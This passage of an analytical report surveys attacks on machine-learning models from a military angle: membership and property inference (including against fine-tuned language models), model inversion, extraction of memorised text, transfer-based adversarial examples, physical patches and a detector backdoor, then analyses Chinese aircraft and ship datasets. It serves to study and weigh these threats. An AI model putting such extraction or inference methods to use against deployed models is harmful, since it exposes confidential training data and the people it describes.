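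One attack got stronger with more data and did better than LiRA on a medical image dataset with two categories and many examples of each. However, the attacker needed the model's weights and every training record except the one being tested, and a real enemy is very unlikely to have both.

### The dispute over language models

Membership tests on large language models have been more disputed, because training even one shadow model of that size is very expensive. Many researchers therefore used tests that need no shadow models, and several papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

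In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) summarise critics' objection that these papers often used outside texts that appeared after the model's training data ended. Newer texts mention later events and may deal with other topics, so a test could separate them from the training texts by date or subject without detecting membership. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests that needed little compute often barely beat guessing.

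An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake. Suppose a rival wants to know whether the invented army has obtained the rival's 2024 parade photographs, and uses photographs from 2026 for comparison. If the rival repainted its tanks in between, the army's model may be more confident about the 2024 photographs only because it learned from other pictures of tanks in the old paint. The analyst should first check how well someone could tell the two sets apart without using the model.

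Hayes and colleagues asked whether the tests that needed little computation failed because they were weak or because language models leak little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and one billion parameters, on random selections of up to 50 million texts from the same collection of web text. LiRA did only modestly better than guessing. With one pass through the training data, as is common for large models, its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every size of model. A strong test can therefore detect membership in a fair comparison, which partly addresses the critics' objection. The results also suggest that the earlier scores of 0.8 were too high for models trained in the usual way.

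Models leaked more when they were trained repeatedly on the same texts. The AUC for a model with 140 million parameters reached 0.80 after ten passes. A smaller model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.62 for one trained once on all of it. This matters to an army because fine-tuning on a small collection often involves many passes through it.

### Estimating the make-up of a dataset

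Attackers can use shadow models for distribution inference too. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method for an attacker who holds the weights. In one example, the target model detects smiles and was trained on 50,000 photographs, and the attacker wants to know whether 70% of the people in them are men or only half. The attacker builds a dataset to match each possibility, trains many shadow models on each, and then trains a "meta-classifier" to tell from a model's weights which kind of dataset the model was trained on. The attacker then runs the meta-classifier on the target's weights.

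The weights are hard to compare because two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. A meta-classifier that takes the weights in sequence may therefore respond to differences in order that don't affect the calculation. Ganju and colleagues solved this by treating the units in each layer as an unordered set, which made the attack considerably more accurate.

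One demonstration by Ganju's team is close to a military problem. Security teams train models on records from their own computer networks to detect intruders. According to Stock and colleagues, Ganju's team could tell from such a model whether the computers had certain security patches, so its weights held information about the network's weaknesses. Stock and colleagues tried to remove information about a chosen property of the training data from trained neural networks. They could block a particular meta-classifier, but new ones still found the property, probably because traces of it were spread throughout the weights.

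Querying a language model can be enough to reveal the make-up of its training data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned public models on conversations between patients and doctors. Each training set had 6,500 conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. The researchers gave each model three openings, such as a patient's greeting to a doctor, and generated 2,000 texts from each. They then used another language model to classify the patient in each text as male or female, and counted how many there were of each.

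How well this worked depended on which part of the conversations the model had learned to write. When Llama-3, a model from Meta, had learned to write both sides, the estimates were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average. About 500 generated texts were enough to get the error below two points. Asking the model directly for the percentage gave average errors between 4 and 20 points.

Counting worked badly when the model had been trained to write only the doctor's answers. The average error was about 24 points when the true share was 30%. The patient's words usually reveal the patient's sex, and this model had not been trained to produce them. Its output probably reflected the tendencies of Llama-3 before fine-tuning, which wrote about women in 63% of its texts.

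For these models, Huang and colleagues got better results by training shadow models and comparing how often certain words appeared, which cut the errors for Llama-3 to between 7 and 11 points. The attacker needed a lot of inside information, including the original model, the fine-tuning method, the size of the dataset and thousands of similar conversations. When the researchers attacked an older Llama model without knowing which model the owner had started from, the error rose from about 7 points to 20 for two of the three shares.

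They also estimated how common three medical topics were in a set of 50,000 conversations. For the version of Llama-3 that wrote both sides of a conversation, the average errors were 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of the conversations), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for childbirth (10.6%). The original Llama-3 hardly ever wrote about childbirth, and the researchers suspect that its safety training discouraged the subject. A public model that avoids writing about weapons might distort an estimate in the same way.

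Suppose the invented army fine-tunes a language model on its old intelligence reports. A user might get a fair idea of which countries the army focuses on by having the model write a few thousand new reports and counting the countries in them. The count would be less reliable if the model had learned only to answer questions about the reports. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that alignment, further training that shapes how a model responds, can protect against the attack by Huang and colleagues.

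### Recovering pictures

Model inversion produces a picture of what a model associates with a category. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and keeps changing it to raise the model's score for, say, one person's name. Fredrikson and colleagues used this method in 2015 to recover recognisable faces from a face recognition model. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) repeated the attack on a set of greyscale photographs of 40 people, ten of each, and reported that the results were very close to the originals.

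Faces suit inversion because every image in a category shows the same person. Inversion produces something like an average of a category's images, and Shokri and colleagues note that it does not produce an actual member of the training set. The invented army's "cargo truck" category contains many models of truck from many angles, so the average would probably be a meaningless blur. The bridge-layer category is more exposed, since its 150 images may show only five vehicles on the same concrete apron.

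Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm (2019), in *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks*, studied an attacker who knows only a model's general purpose, such as recognising faces. They used an image generator to restrict the search to realistic faces, which gives more convincing pictures. However, a rival that used a generator trained on its own tank photographs might be misled by a sharp image of a tank whose details came from the generator rather than the army's data.

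*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tries to recover the training examples themselves. If the adversary can only query the model, the paper suggests copying the model and then attacking the copy.

In his 2023 talk, Kegelmeyer illustrated inversion with a hypothetical military model that sorts vehicles into enemy tanks, enemy trucks, friendly tanks, friendly trucks and school buses. He argued that if the model outputs a score for every category, an attacker may be able to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. If it outputs only the label "enemy tank", it is protected against this attack, but the operator can't tell a confident classification from one where the scores were 0.4 for "enemy tank" and 0.2 for "school bus". Kegelmeyer reported no experiment on such a system.

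### Recovering text

A language model predicts the next word or character, so it may complete a secret that it has memorised. Kegelmeyer and colleagues gave the example of a model trained on text containing someone's social security number. An attacker could enter the words that came before the number and see which digits the model assigned the highest probability.

Modern language models reproduce some of their training text. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cooper, Gokaslan and others, who extracted memorised pieces of copyrighted books from models with downloadable weights. Popular books probably appear many times in web data, whole or in quotations, which would make them easier to memorise than a report that appears once.

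Hayes and colleagues got very different results from their own models. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for their model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those next 50 tokens. A membership test can therefore detect a training text that the model is very unlikely to repeat.

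That experiment used a small model trained on each text once. A larger model trained many times on the same few thousand intelligence reports might well reproduce more of them, especially any standard passages that appear in every report.

### Applying the results to a military model

None of these experiments attacked a military model. The invented army's detector has a small, uneven training set and draws boxes around objects instead of labelling whole images. Engineers retrain it whenever useful footage comes back from operations.

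The finding that models leak more when there are fewer examples probably generalizes, since it appeared across several datasets and some theory supports it. But Bai and colleagues used the same number of examples in every category, so their results don't cover datasets with a long tail.

Near-identical frames could also change what a membership test detects. If the detector has trained on 30 frames of one bridge-layer, it may be unusually confident about any picture of that vehicle, including pictures the army never had. The test would wrongly identify those pictures as training data, but a rival might still learn that the army had filmed that particular vehicle.

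A rival state may lack some of the resources that the attackers in these experiments had. For the strongest membership tests, the researchers trained shadow models on data from the same source as the target model's training data. A state can afford to train 256 small detectors, but it may have no footage from the army's range. Jebreel and Sánchez cite evidence that even a mild mismatch between the shadow models and the target can produce more false alarms. Finding similar data is easier for a rival that wants to know whether the army has pictures of the rival's own vehicles, because it can take as many similar pictures as it likes.

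Distribution inference from weights seems to fit the case of a captured drone better. The enemy holds the weights and may have only a few questions, such as whether the training data included much snow. The enemy would still have to imitate the army's training methods, and a meta-classifier that can distinguish proportions of 50% and 70% may not be able to distinguish 2% from 4%. Counting generated texts does not work on a vehicle detector, because a detector doesn't generate text.

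The protection Kegelmeyer described works only against people who query the system, because an enemy with the weights can usually read the scores for every category.

It is also unclear how well results for classifiers apply to detectors. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked models that label every pixel of an image and found that, under some assumptions about the attacker, these leaked considerably more than classifiers. A detector also gives more output per image than a classifier, so it might leak more, but that is a guess. These experiments used photographs, so applying their results to radar images is a further extrapolation.

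Repeated retraining could make older footage either less or more exposed. Hayes and colleagues found that texts a model saw late in training tended to be easier to identify than those it saw early. If detectors behave the same way, the newest footage is the most exposed, and it may also be the footage an army has the most reason to protect. However, their finding comes from models that saw each text once. The army's engineers might include the old range footage in every round of training, which would give the model many more chances to memorise it. An enemy who captured one drone in March and another in September could also compare the two versions of the model for signs of what the army had added.

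## Experiments on whether knowing the training data helps to deceive a model

An enemy who copies the invented army's training folder from a contractor but never captures a drone has the data without the model's weights. The enemy may want the drone to miss a tank or report it as a truck. Researchers call an input altered to cause such a mistake an adversarial example.

Without the weights, the enemy can't calculate the best alterations on the real model, but can train a surrogate model on the copied images and labels and look for alterations that fool the surrogate. Some of those alterations may also fool the real model if it learned similar patterns from the same examples. Researchers call this transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the case where the attacker sends no queries to the real model while preparing the alterations, which is probably how it would be in war.

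The enemy can also train a surrogate model without stealing anything. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the weights. It notes that an attacker without the training data can collect a substitute set, ideally from the same kind of source. The value of a leak is therefore how much more often the enemy deceives the model using the army's data than using data it collected itself.

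Most experiments are digital, meaning researchers alter the image file. In a physical test they alter the scene and film it, which is much closer to what an enemy would have to do.

### Varying what the attacker knows

In their study for RAND, Zhang and colleagues directly compared attackers with different levels of knowledge. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the LiRA experiments, and it classified 73% of new images correctly. They then attacked it digitally under five assumptions about what the attacker had.

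| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 63 | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| The network's design only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Having the training data helped an attacker who knew the model's design lower its accuracy by five more percentage points, and one who had guessed the design wrongly by two more. Gaps this small could come from chance differences between training runs. Even the attacker with neither the data nor the correct design cut accuracy to 18%, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough to disrupt an operation. When they blurred this attacker's images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

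The experiment may understate how much a leak helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the uninformed attacker's surrogate closely resembled the target. Footage from a military range would probably be harder to imitate. The researchers expect results to vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on its own models. They still advise it to protect weights and training data first, although they concede in a note that such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their test.

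Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested attackers whose images came from a different source than the target model's. For each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they built one collection from Bing's image search and another from Google's. They trained 72 models, varying the image source, the network design and the balance between the two categories, and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks worked better when the attacker's surrogate model had the same design as the target, even if their training images came from different search engines. When the designs differed, attacks barely worked.

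A wrong guess about the model's design reduced the attack's success far less in the RAND test than in the experiments by Alecci and colleagues, who used three quite different designs. This is probably because the surrogate in the RAND test was a smaller version of the same kind of network.

Alecci and colleagues also found that images from a rare category were easier to disguise. When only 20% of the target's training images showed men, attackers could reliably get it to classify men as women, whatever the balance in their own data. Getting it to classify women as men was extremely hard. If this holds for vehicles, the invented army's bridge-layers would be easier to disguise than its cargo trucks, and an enemy who had seen the category counts would know this. But the models tested had only two categories, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not extend to models with more.

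In about a quarter of comparisons, crude changes to a picture, made without using any model, worked better than alterations calculated with a surrogate model. This happened most often when the surrogate and the target model had different designs.

### Sharing images and sharing categories

Knowing the label scheme may matter separately from having the images. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained surrogate and target models of the same design on equal amounts of data. They varied how many categories the two models shared and what share of the images in those categories both were trained on. They measured an attack's success by how far the target's accuracy fell.

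The correlation between attack success and overlap in training data varied by dataset, though one would expect attacks to work better as the overlap grows. In two datasets with 100 categories, success rose with the share of common images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was 0.32 in a dataset of clothing pictures and −0.43 in CIFAR-10, where attackers tended to do worse when they had more of the target's data. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this.

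Sharing more categories didn't reliably help either, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to 0.82. But on the two larger collections, results varied more between runs when the models shared few categories. That matters to an enemy with only one chance to hide a tank. A leaked label scheme might be more useful for predicting whether a deception will work than for making it work.

Even that benefit may be small. Richards and colleagues developed a modified attack that required no knowledge of the target's categories and removed most of the variation. Its success rose with the share of common images, as expected.

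In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), of the defence company Thales, attacked models that detect faked faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against the model they had designed it on, and 89.8% of the time against models of other designs. With faces from a different collection, the rates were 65.1% and 66.7%. They conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution to do serious damage, and at first the results seem to support this.

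However, every surrogate in the experiment was trained on the same dataset as its target model, and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has the training data and wants to disguise something unfamiliar to the target.

### Digital tests on aerial and radar data

Transfer has been much weaker in some tests on overhead images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) attacked models that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. On average, alterations fooled the model they were designed on 88% of the time and other models only 4%. The highest rate between two different models was 27%, and those two shared a major component. Each surrogate and target apparently trained on the same images, so knowing the training data helped an attacker little when the surrogate's design differed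 from the target's.

*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem in recognising objects seen from above. Traditional methods often fit an alteration too closely to the surrogate, so it works less well on other models.

Results for radar signals were very different. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) reports attack success rates of 76.85% and 71.17% against nine models of various designs that the attacker had not seen. It attributes this to a method that accounts for how a radar receiver processes signals, and reports that methods designed for photographs did poorly. Knowledge of the sensor seems to have helped the attacker a great deal.

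We can't conclude much from the gap between 4% and 77%, because the tasks and data have little in common. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that even attacks on the same kind of model are nearly impossible to compare thoroughly, because researchers lack a standard evaluation.

The test closest to the invented army's detector comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used public footage of seven military and two civilian vehicles, filmed in visible light by day and in infrared by day and night. They trained a separate detector for each of the three conditions. They assumed that the attacker has the detector's weights and can alter the video before it reaches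 the detector. They consider this unlikely in practice because military systems have several layers of security.

This attacker needed very little data. An alteration prepared on two of the vehicles cut the mean average precision for the other seven from 62 to 2 in daytime infrared, from 63 to 8 in night-time infrared and from 70 to 19 in visible light. An alteration prepared at a single distance cut the score at seven other distances by 89% on average. The median cut is given as over 95% in the abstract but 90% in the detailed results. An enemy who has the weights may therefore gain little from also having the training data.

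The alterations worked poorly on detectors for the other conditions, cutting their scores by 2% to 42%. All three detectors had the same design and were trained on the same vehicles. Each had its own weights, so the test can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the weights. But it suggests that a surrogate trained on the right vehicles with the wrong sensor would be a poor guide for designing such alterations.

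### Physical tests

Success on a computer often doesn't carry over to outdoor tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of a vehicle detector and compared three arrangements of printed patterns. The most effective arrangement on the computer reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86% on average. Outdoors, a different arrangement worked best and left the confidence at about 20% to 34% of its normal level. An attacker who had tested only on a computer would have picked a less effective arrangement for outdoor use, even with the detector's weights.

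Zhang and colleagues had less success with a Jeep filmed from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They used three detectors, each trained on a different dataset, and again gave the attacker the weights. Digital patterns reduced detection almost to zero. Printed ones disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

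Zhang and colleagues consider a plausible military case in which the sensor is as far as 250 km away. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out using it on anything that moves. They also calculate that a pattern that worked on 99% of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video. This assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are unrelated. Those frames look much alike, so the errors probably come in runs, and the real gaps between detections could be longer.

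*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a system that recognises targets in radar images, although many papers call their simulations physical attacks. The paper's own attack succeeded 69.1% of the time in simulation against a model whose weights the attacker knew.

Lemeire and colleagues also point out that labelled radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and many operational datasets are confidential. They say that a mismatch between the surrogate's data and the target's may weaken transfer. A leak of radar data could therefore help an enemy more than a leak of photographs, since a substitute would be harder to build. No experiment here measures the size of this difference.

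Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) studied physical attacks at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* describes a method for evaluating patterns placed in a scene and the factors that affect their success. The team also put a backdoor into a common object detector, so that a chosen trigger would cause a mistake. A backdoor requires interfering with the training, so a leak alone wouldn't allow it.

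### Whether simpler methods work better

The rest of the RAND study examines whether adversarial examples would be worth an opponent's effort. The imagined American system searches for a valuable enemy asset, and people check whatever it finds. Zhang and colleagues considered only attempts to hide the asset and left decoys for later work. They also ruled out digital tampering, because an enemy who had broken into the network could do more damage in other ways.

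The radar experiment used a detector trained on images of ten types of military vehicle. Simulating strong reflections on top of the vehicles reduced its mean average precision from 57 to 32, while reflections at random places in the scene had no effect. This method required no knowledge of the training data. After retraining on examples with the added reflections, the detector scored 56. Zhang and colleagues call the method a poor tactic because the reflections also draw attention to the area.

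An experiment on intercepted speech used a system that identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. An adversarial method cut this to 70%, while ordinary static cut it to 56% and another simple degradation of the recording cut it to 32%. The adversarial method failed when the recordings were sent by radio.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, because its designers built it to fool systems that transcribe speech. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a system that identifies speakers, partly because few trained transcription models were publicly available. They also cite a newer method that needs only queries to a model and succeeded in 34% to 68% of transfer tests. They thought attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use, though mostly under laboratory conditions.

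Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out physically, and other ways of hiding something are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study and similarly argues that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical, provided the attacker can get into the network. Zhang and colleagues published in December 2022, so their tests provide little evidence about the newest detectors or attacks.

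Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute is more worried. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, published by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, Alhajjar argues that transfer lets attackers deceive a model they have no access to. Alhajjar writes that a team at the institute has demonstrated this many times, but gives no success rates. Alhajjar also expects military opponents to have the time and ability to develop such attacks, and expects armed forces to send AI systems into areas those opponents control.

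RAND's own figures support Alhajjar's claim that an attacker can do without the training data, because an attacker with no inside knowledge achieved 55 points, compared with 65 for one who had the model's weights. If Alhajjar is right, keeping the data secret gives only limited protection against this kind of attack. The two disagree mainly about whether a deception that works on a computer will work in the field.

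Deceptive patterns can also be detected. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, describes a model trained to find ten such patterns in overhead images. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But the test used the same ten patterns as the training, so an unfamiliar one might be harder to detect.

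### Objects that the label scheme leaves out

If a model never learned to recognise an object, an enemy may not need to deceive the model. The invented army's label scheme has no category for air defence vehicles, so an enemy who reads it might conclude that the drone can't recognise them.

The RAND Jeep test suggests that this conclusion would often be wrong. None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" category, yet all three drew a box around the Jeep in most frames when it had no patterns on it. Two of them called it a vehicle, and the third, trained on the satellite dataset xView, often called it a building. An air defence vehicle on a tank chassis might likewise appear on the army's screen as a tank. The enemy could then learn more from the missing category about what the drone will call the vehicle than about whether the drone will find it.

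The test was not designed to study unfamiliar objects, and other things may have caused the errors. The xView detector had learned from satellite images of towns, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on drone footage of a desert, where it might have misread even a familiar type of car.

An object that appears unlabelled in the training images differs from one the model has never seen. If air defence vehicles often appeared in the army's footage without boxes, the model would have learned to ignore them, as with the vehicles under nets. An enemy with the images could tell whether the vehicles were unlabelled or absent, but an enemy with only the list of categories could not.

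Having plenty of examples doesn't guarantee good detection either. Van Lier and colleagues gave each vehicle equal weight in their training data, but even before any attack their detectors did very badly on one, a tracked carrier towing a gun. Average precision for the carrier was 11 in daytime infrared, 25 at night and 7 in visible light, against 79, 79 and 93 for a tank. The towed gun may have made it unclear where the bounding box should end, in which case the detectors may have found the vehicle but drawn the box badly. An enemy who had seen only the category counts would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

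How a system handles a doubtful object can matter more than whether it has a category for that object. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona in 2018. The system had categories for pedestrians and bicycles, but it changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement. It also assumed that anything it labelled "Other" was standing still. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. An outsider could not have found this weakness in the training images or the list of categories, because it lay in the rules for using the labels.

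## What published datasets and procurement notices show

Outsiders can sometimes get training data without stealing it. Chinese universities have published satellite images with military aircraft and warships labelled by type, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has posted procurement notices for AI systems on the open web. An analyst could use the datasets to judge what Chinese models can recognise and the notices to judge what the PLA wants. Analysts can easily infer too much from either, but they can catch some mistakes by comparing several sources.

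### The aircraft in MAR20

*MAR20* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset for recognising military aircraft from above. The dataset contains 3,842 Google Earth images of 60 military airports around the world, with 22,341 aircraft each labelled as one of 20 types. Yu and Cheng, who work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, describe aircraft recognition as vital for reconnaissance, early warning and intelligence analysis.

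Of the 20 aircraft types, 14 are American, six are Russian and none is Chinese. The American types include F-22 and F-16 fighters, B-52 bombers, and the tankers and radar aircraft that support long-range operations. Given the stated purpose, the Chinese researchers probably want models that can monitor foreign air bases, especially American ones. But the list doesn't show whose aircraft they had in mind, since Taiwan also flies F-16s and China itself flies the Su-35.

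### Scores for each aircraft

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPMR*, trained a new detector on MAR20 at Beihang University in Beijing and reported a mean AP of 85.82. They used 1,331 images for training and 2,511 for testing. They published a score for each aircraft type, but labelled the types A1 to A20 instead of naming them. An analyst needs a key to identify the aircraft, and other papers suggest two different ones. *FAMA-DET* lists the types in what appears to be the order of the original MAR20 paper, while *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) matches them to the codes differently.

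| Code | AP | Aircraft, if the codes follow the order in *FAMA-DET* | Aircraft according to *Beyond Open Vocabulary* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 88.67 | Su-35 | Su-35 |
| A2 | 90.28 | C-130 | Tu-160 |
| A3 | 89.05 | C-17 | Tu-22 |
| A4 | 85.19 | C-5 | Tu-95 |
| A5 | 76.95 | F-16 | Su-34 |
| A6 | 90.82 | Tu-160 | Su-24 |
| A7 | 90.19 | E-3 | C-130 |
| A8 | 88.71 | B-52 | C-17 |
| A9 | 90.86 | P-3C | F-22 |
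| A10 | 90.86 | B-1B | F-16 |
| A11 | 86.04 | E-8 | E-3 |
| A12 | 88.00 | Tu-22 | B-52 |
| A13 | 77.87 | F-15 | P-3C |
| A14 | 89.29 | KC-135 | B-1B |
| A15 | 67.05 | F-22 | E-8 |
| A16 | 84.99 | F/A-18 | F-15 |
| A17 | 90.35 | Tu-95 | KC-135 |
| A18 | 84.05 | KC-10 | C-5 |
| A19 | 86.18 | Su-34 | F/A-18 |
| A20 | 81.05 | Su-24 | KC-10 |

The two keys agree only on A1. Under the first, the F-22, a stealth fighter, has the lowest score. Under the second, the F-22 has one of the two highest scores, and the lowest is for the E-8, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. An analyst using the wrong key would therefore place the F-22 at or near the wrong end of the ranking.

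In *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different detector on a benchmark that includes MAR20. It scored 77.8 on fighters and 88.6 on bombers. With the first key, the detector built by Li and colleagues shows a similar gap, averaging 79.1 on the five fighters and 89.7 on the five bombers. With the second key, the averages are 88.3 and 88.4, which leaves almost no gap. The first key is therefore very likely correct, which would make the F-22 the aircraft with the lowest score.

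The images probably cause more of the difficulty than the detector does. Li and colleagues compared six detectors on each aircraft type, and A15 had one of the two lowest scores with every detector. Fighters are small, and several look alike from above. The images came from Google Earth, so the result doesn't show that the PLA has trouble finding F-22s in images from its own satellites. With the first key, the average is 85.1 for the American types and 87.5 for the Russian ones, so there is no sign that anyone has tuned the detector to do best on American aircraft.

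MAR20 scores are also a poor measure of how fast Chinese models are improving. *ORDR-DETR* (2026), on another recent detector, reports a score of 85.80, almost the same as Li and colleagues' result. Oriented R-CNN, a detector from 2021, scored 82.71 in their tests but 85.8 in tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who paired it with a more modern image-processing network. An analyst comparing the 2026 results with the lower of these scores would see about three points of progress, but almost none with the higher one.

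A model's scores may also fall at an airfield it has never seen. *FAMA-DET* divided MAR20's training images into new subsets and kept all the images of each airfield in the same subset, so that a model could not train on one picture of an airfield and be tested on another picture of the same runways and parking areas.

### Counting the examples

Zhang, Xu and colleagues published the PSP benchmark in June 2026. It covers 30 aircraft models and 106 ship classes (groups of ships built to the same design). Dividing the number of labelled examples by the number of types gives a first idea of how well PSP covers each type.

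| | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 30 | 106 |
| Labelled examples | 51,788 | 5,214 |
| Average examples per type | 1,726 | 49 |
| Mean AP of the same detector | 67.6 | 82.5 |

The aircraft data cover few types but have 35 times as many examples per type as the ship data. The scores in the last row are better for ships than for aircraft, although an analyst who had only the counts would expect a model trained on PSP to do better on aircraft.

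Splitting the aircraft into two groups explains most of this. PSP takes its 20 military types and their 22,341 examples from MAR20. The other ten types are civil airliners, with 29,447 examples from a Chinese dataset that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *FAIR1M*. The airliners have about 2,945 examples per type and the military aircraft 1,117, but the detector's mean AP is 30.9 for airliners and 86.0 for military aircraft. The overall average of 1,726 examples per type describes neither group, and it makes it harder to see that PSP, despite its size, adds no military aircraft to those in MAR20.

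The average of 49 examples per ship class is misleading too. The three most common classes account for over 30% of the ships, so the other 103 average at most 35 examples each. More than 70 classes have fewer than 40 examples. The test set contains only 91 of the 106 classes, so the detector is untested on the other 15.

High scores for the rarest ships may be unreliable. The detector scored 100 on 12 of the 17 classes with fewer than ten training examples each. On one of those 12, the Pigeon class, the three other detectors in the comparison all scored 0. A gap between 0 and 100 suggests that the test set has only one or two Pigeons. If so, the score is about as uninformative as the one for the invented army's bridge-layers.

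Some of these classes also consist of a single ship, such as the *Príncipe de Asturias*, a retired Spanish aircraft carrier. Zhang, Xu and colleagues split their ship images at random between training and testing, so the detector may have been trained on one picture of the carrier at its pier and tested on another. A score of 100 would then show that the detector can recognise this ship in this harbour, but not that it could do so at sea.

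Repeated views of the same ship may inflate the counts as well. In *FGSD*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe a dataset of 5,634 ships in 43 classes. To get enough examples of some classes, they shifted and rotated the map in Google Earth and captured the same ships again, which they say greatly increased the amount of data. Some of these images may have reached PSP through an intermediate dataset. PSP's 106 classes show that Chinese researchers could find at least a few pictures of many different warships, but for some classes those pictures may all be of one ship.

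### Why a type is on the list

*Muti-type Aircraft of Remote Sensing Images* (2019) attributes MTARSI, an older Chinese collection of aircraft pictures, to Hefei University. Seven specialists in interpreting satellite images labelled its 9,385 images, which come from 36 airports. Of the 20 categories, 19 are American military aircraft and the other is "Boeing". If the list reflected military priorities, it would suggest an even stronger focus on the United States than MAR20 does.

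But three of the types, the B-29 bomber, the A-26 attack aircraft and the P-63 fighter, date from the Second World War, and the PLA has no reason to fear them. Surviving examples mostly belong to museums, some of which keep their aircraft outdoors where satellites can photograph them. The researchers probably included whatever they could find on Google Earth and identify with confidence. American aircraft are easy to identify because the United States publishes a lot about which types it keeps at which base.

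The ship datasets have similar oddities. *ShipRSImageNet* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has 17,573 labelled objects in 50 categories, including the *Midway*, an American aircraft carrier from 1945 that is now a museum in San Diego. PSP includes the *Enterprise* and the *John F. Kennedy*, two retired US Navy carriers. Such ships can stay on a list long after they leave service because the satellite pictures are old, and Chen and colleagues deliberately included historical images.

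Twenty-one of the categories in ShipRSImageNet are specific classes of warship or naval support ship. Eleven are American, six are Japanese and four are Chinese. The Chinese classes are all landing ships, which China would need to invade Taiwan. They may be in the dataset because many of its images come from FGSD, for which Chen and colleagues collected images of 17 ports in China, Japan, the United States and Spain. An analyst might infer that the PLA wants a model that can tell its own landing ships from an enemy's, but the source of the images is a simpler explanation.

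Yu and colleagues probably left Chinese aircraft out of MAR20 on purpose, since Google Earth also shows Chinese air bases. They may have wanted only foreign aircraft, or they may have been wary of publishing labelled pictures of Chinese bases. The availability of images could explain why the dataset includes the E-8. The US Air Force had fewer than 20 of these aircraft, but it kept most of them at one airfield in Georgia, where anyone with Google Earth could find them.

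Some gaps in the lists reflect what a satellite can see. PSP's hierarchy divides ships into six groups, from aircraft carriers to mine warfare vessels, but has none for submarines. ShipRSImageNet puts every kind of submarine in one category. A satellite camera can see submarines only in port or on the surface, so this lack of detail doesn't show that China is uninterested in them. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* lists only five categories for MVRSD, a dataset of vehicles seen from above, and one of these covers all armoured fighting vehicles. Tanks may be too small in such images for labellers to identify the model.

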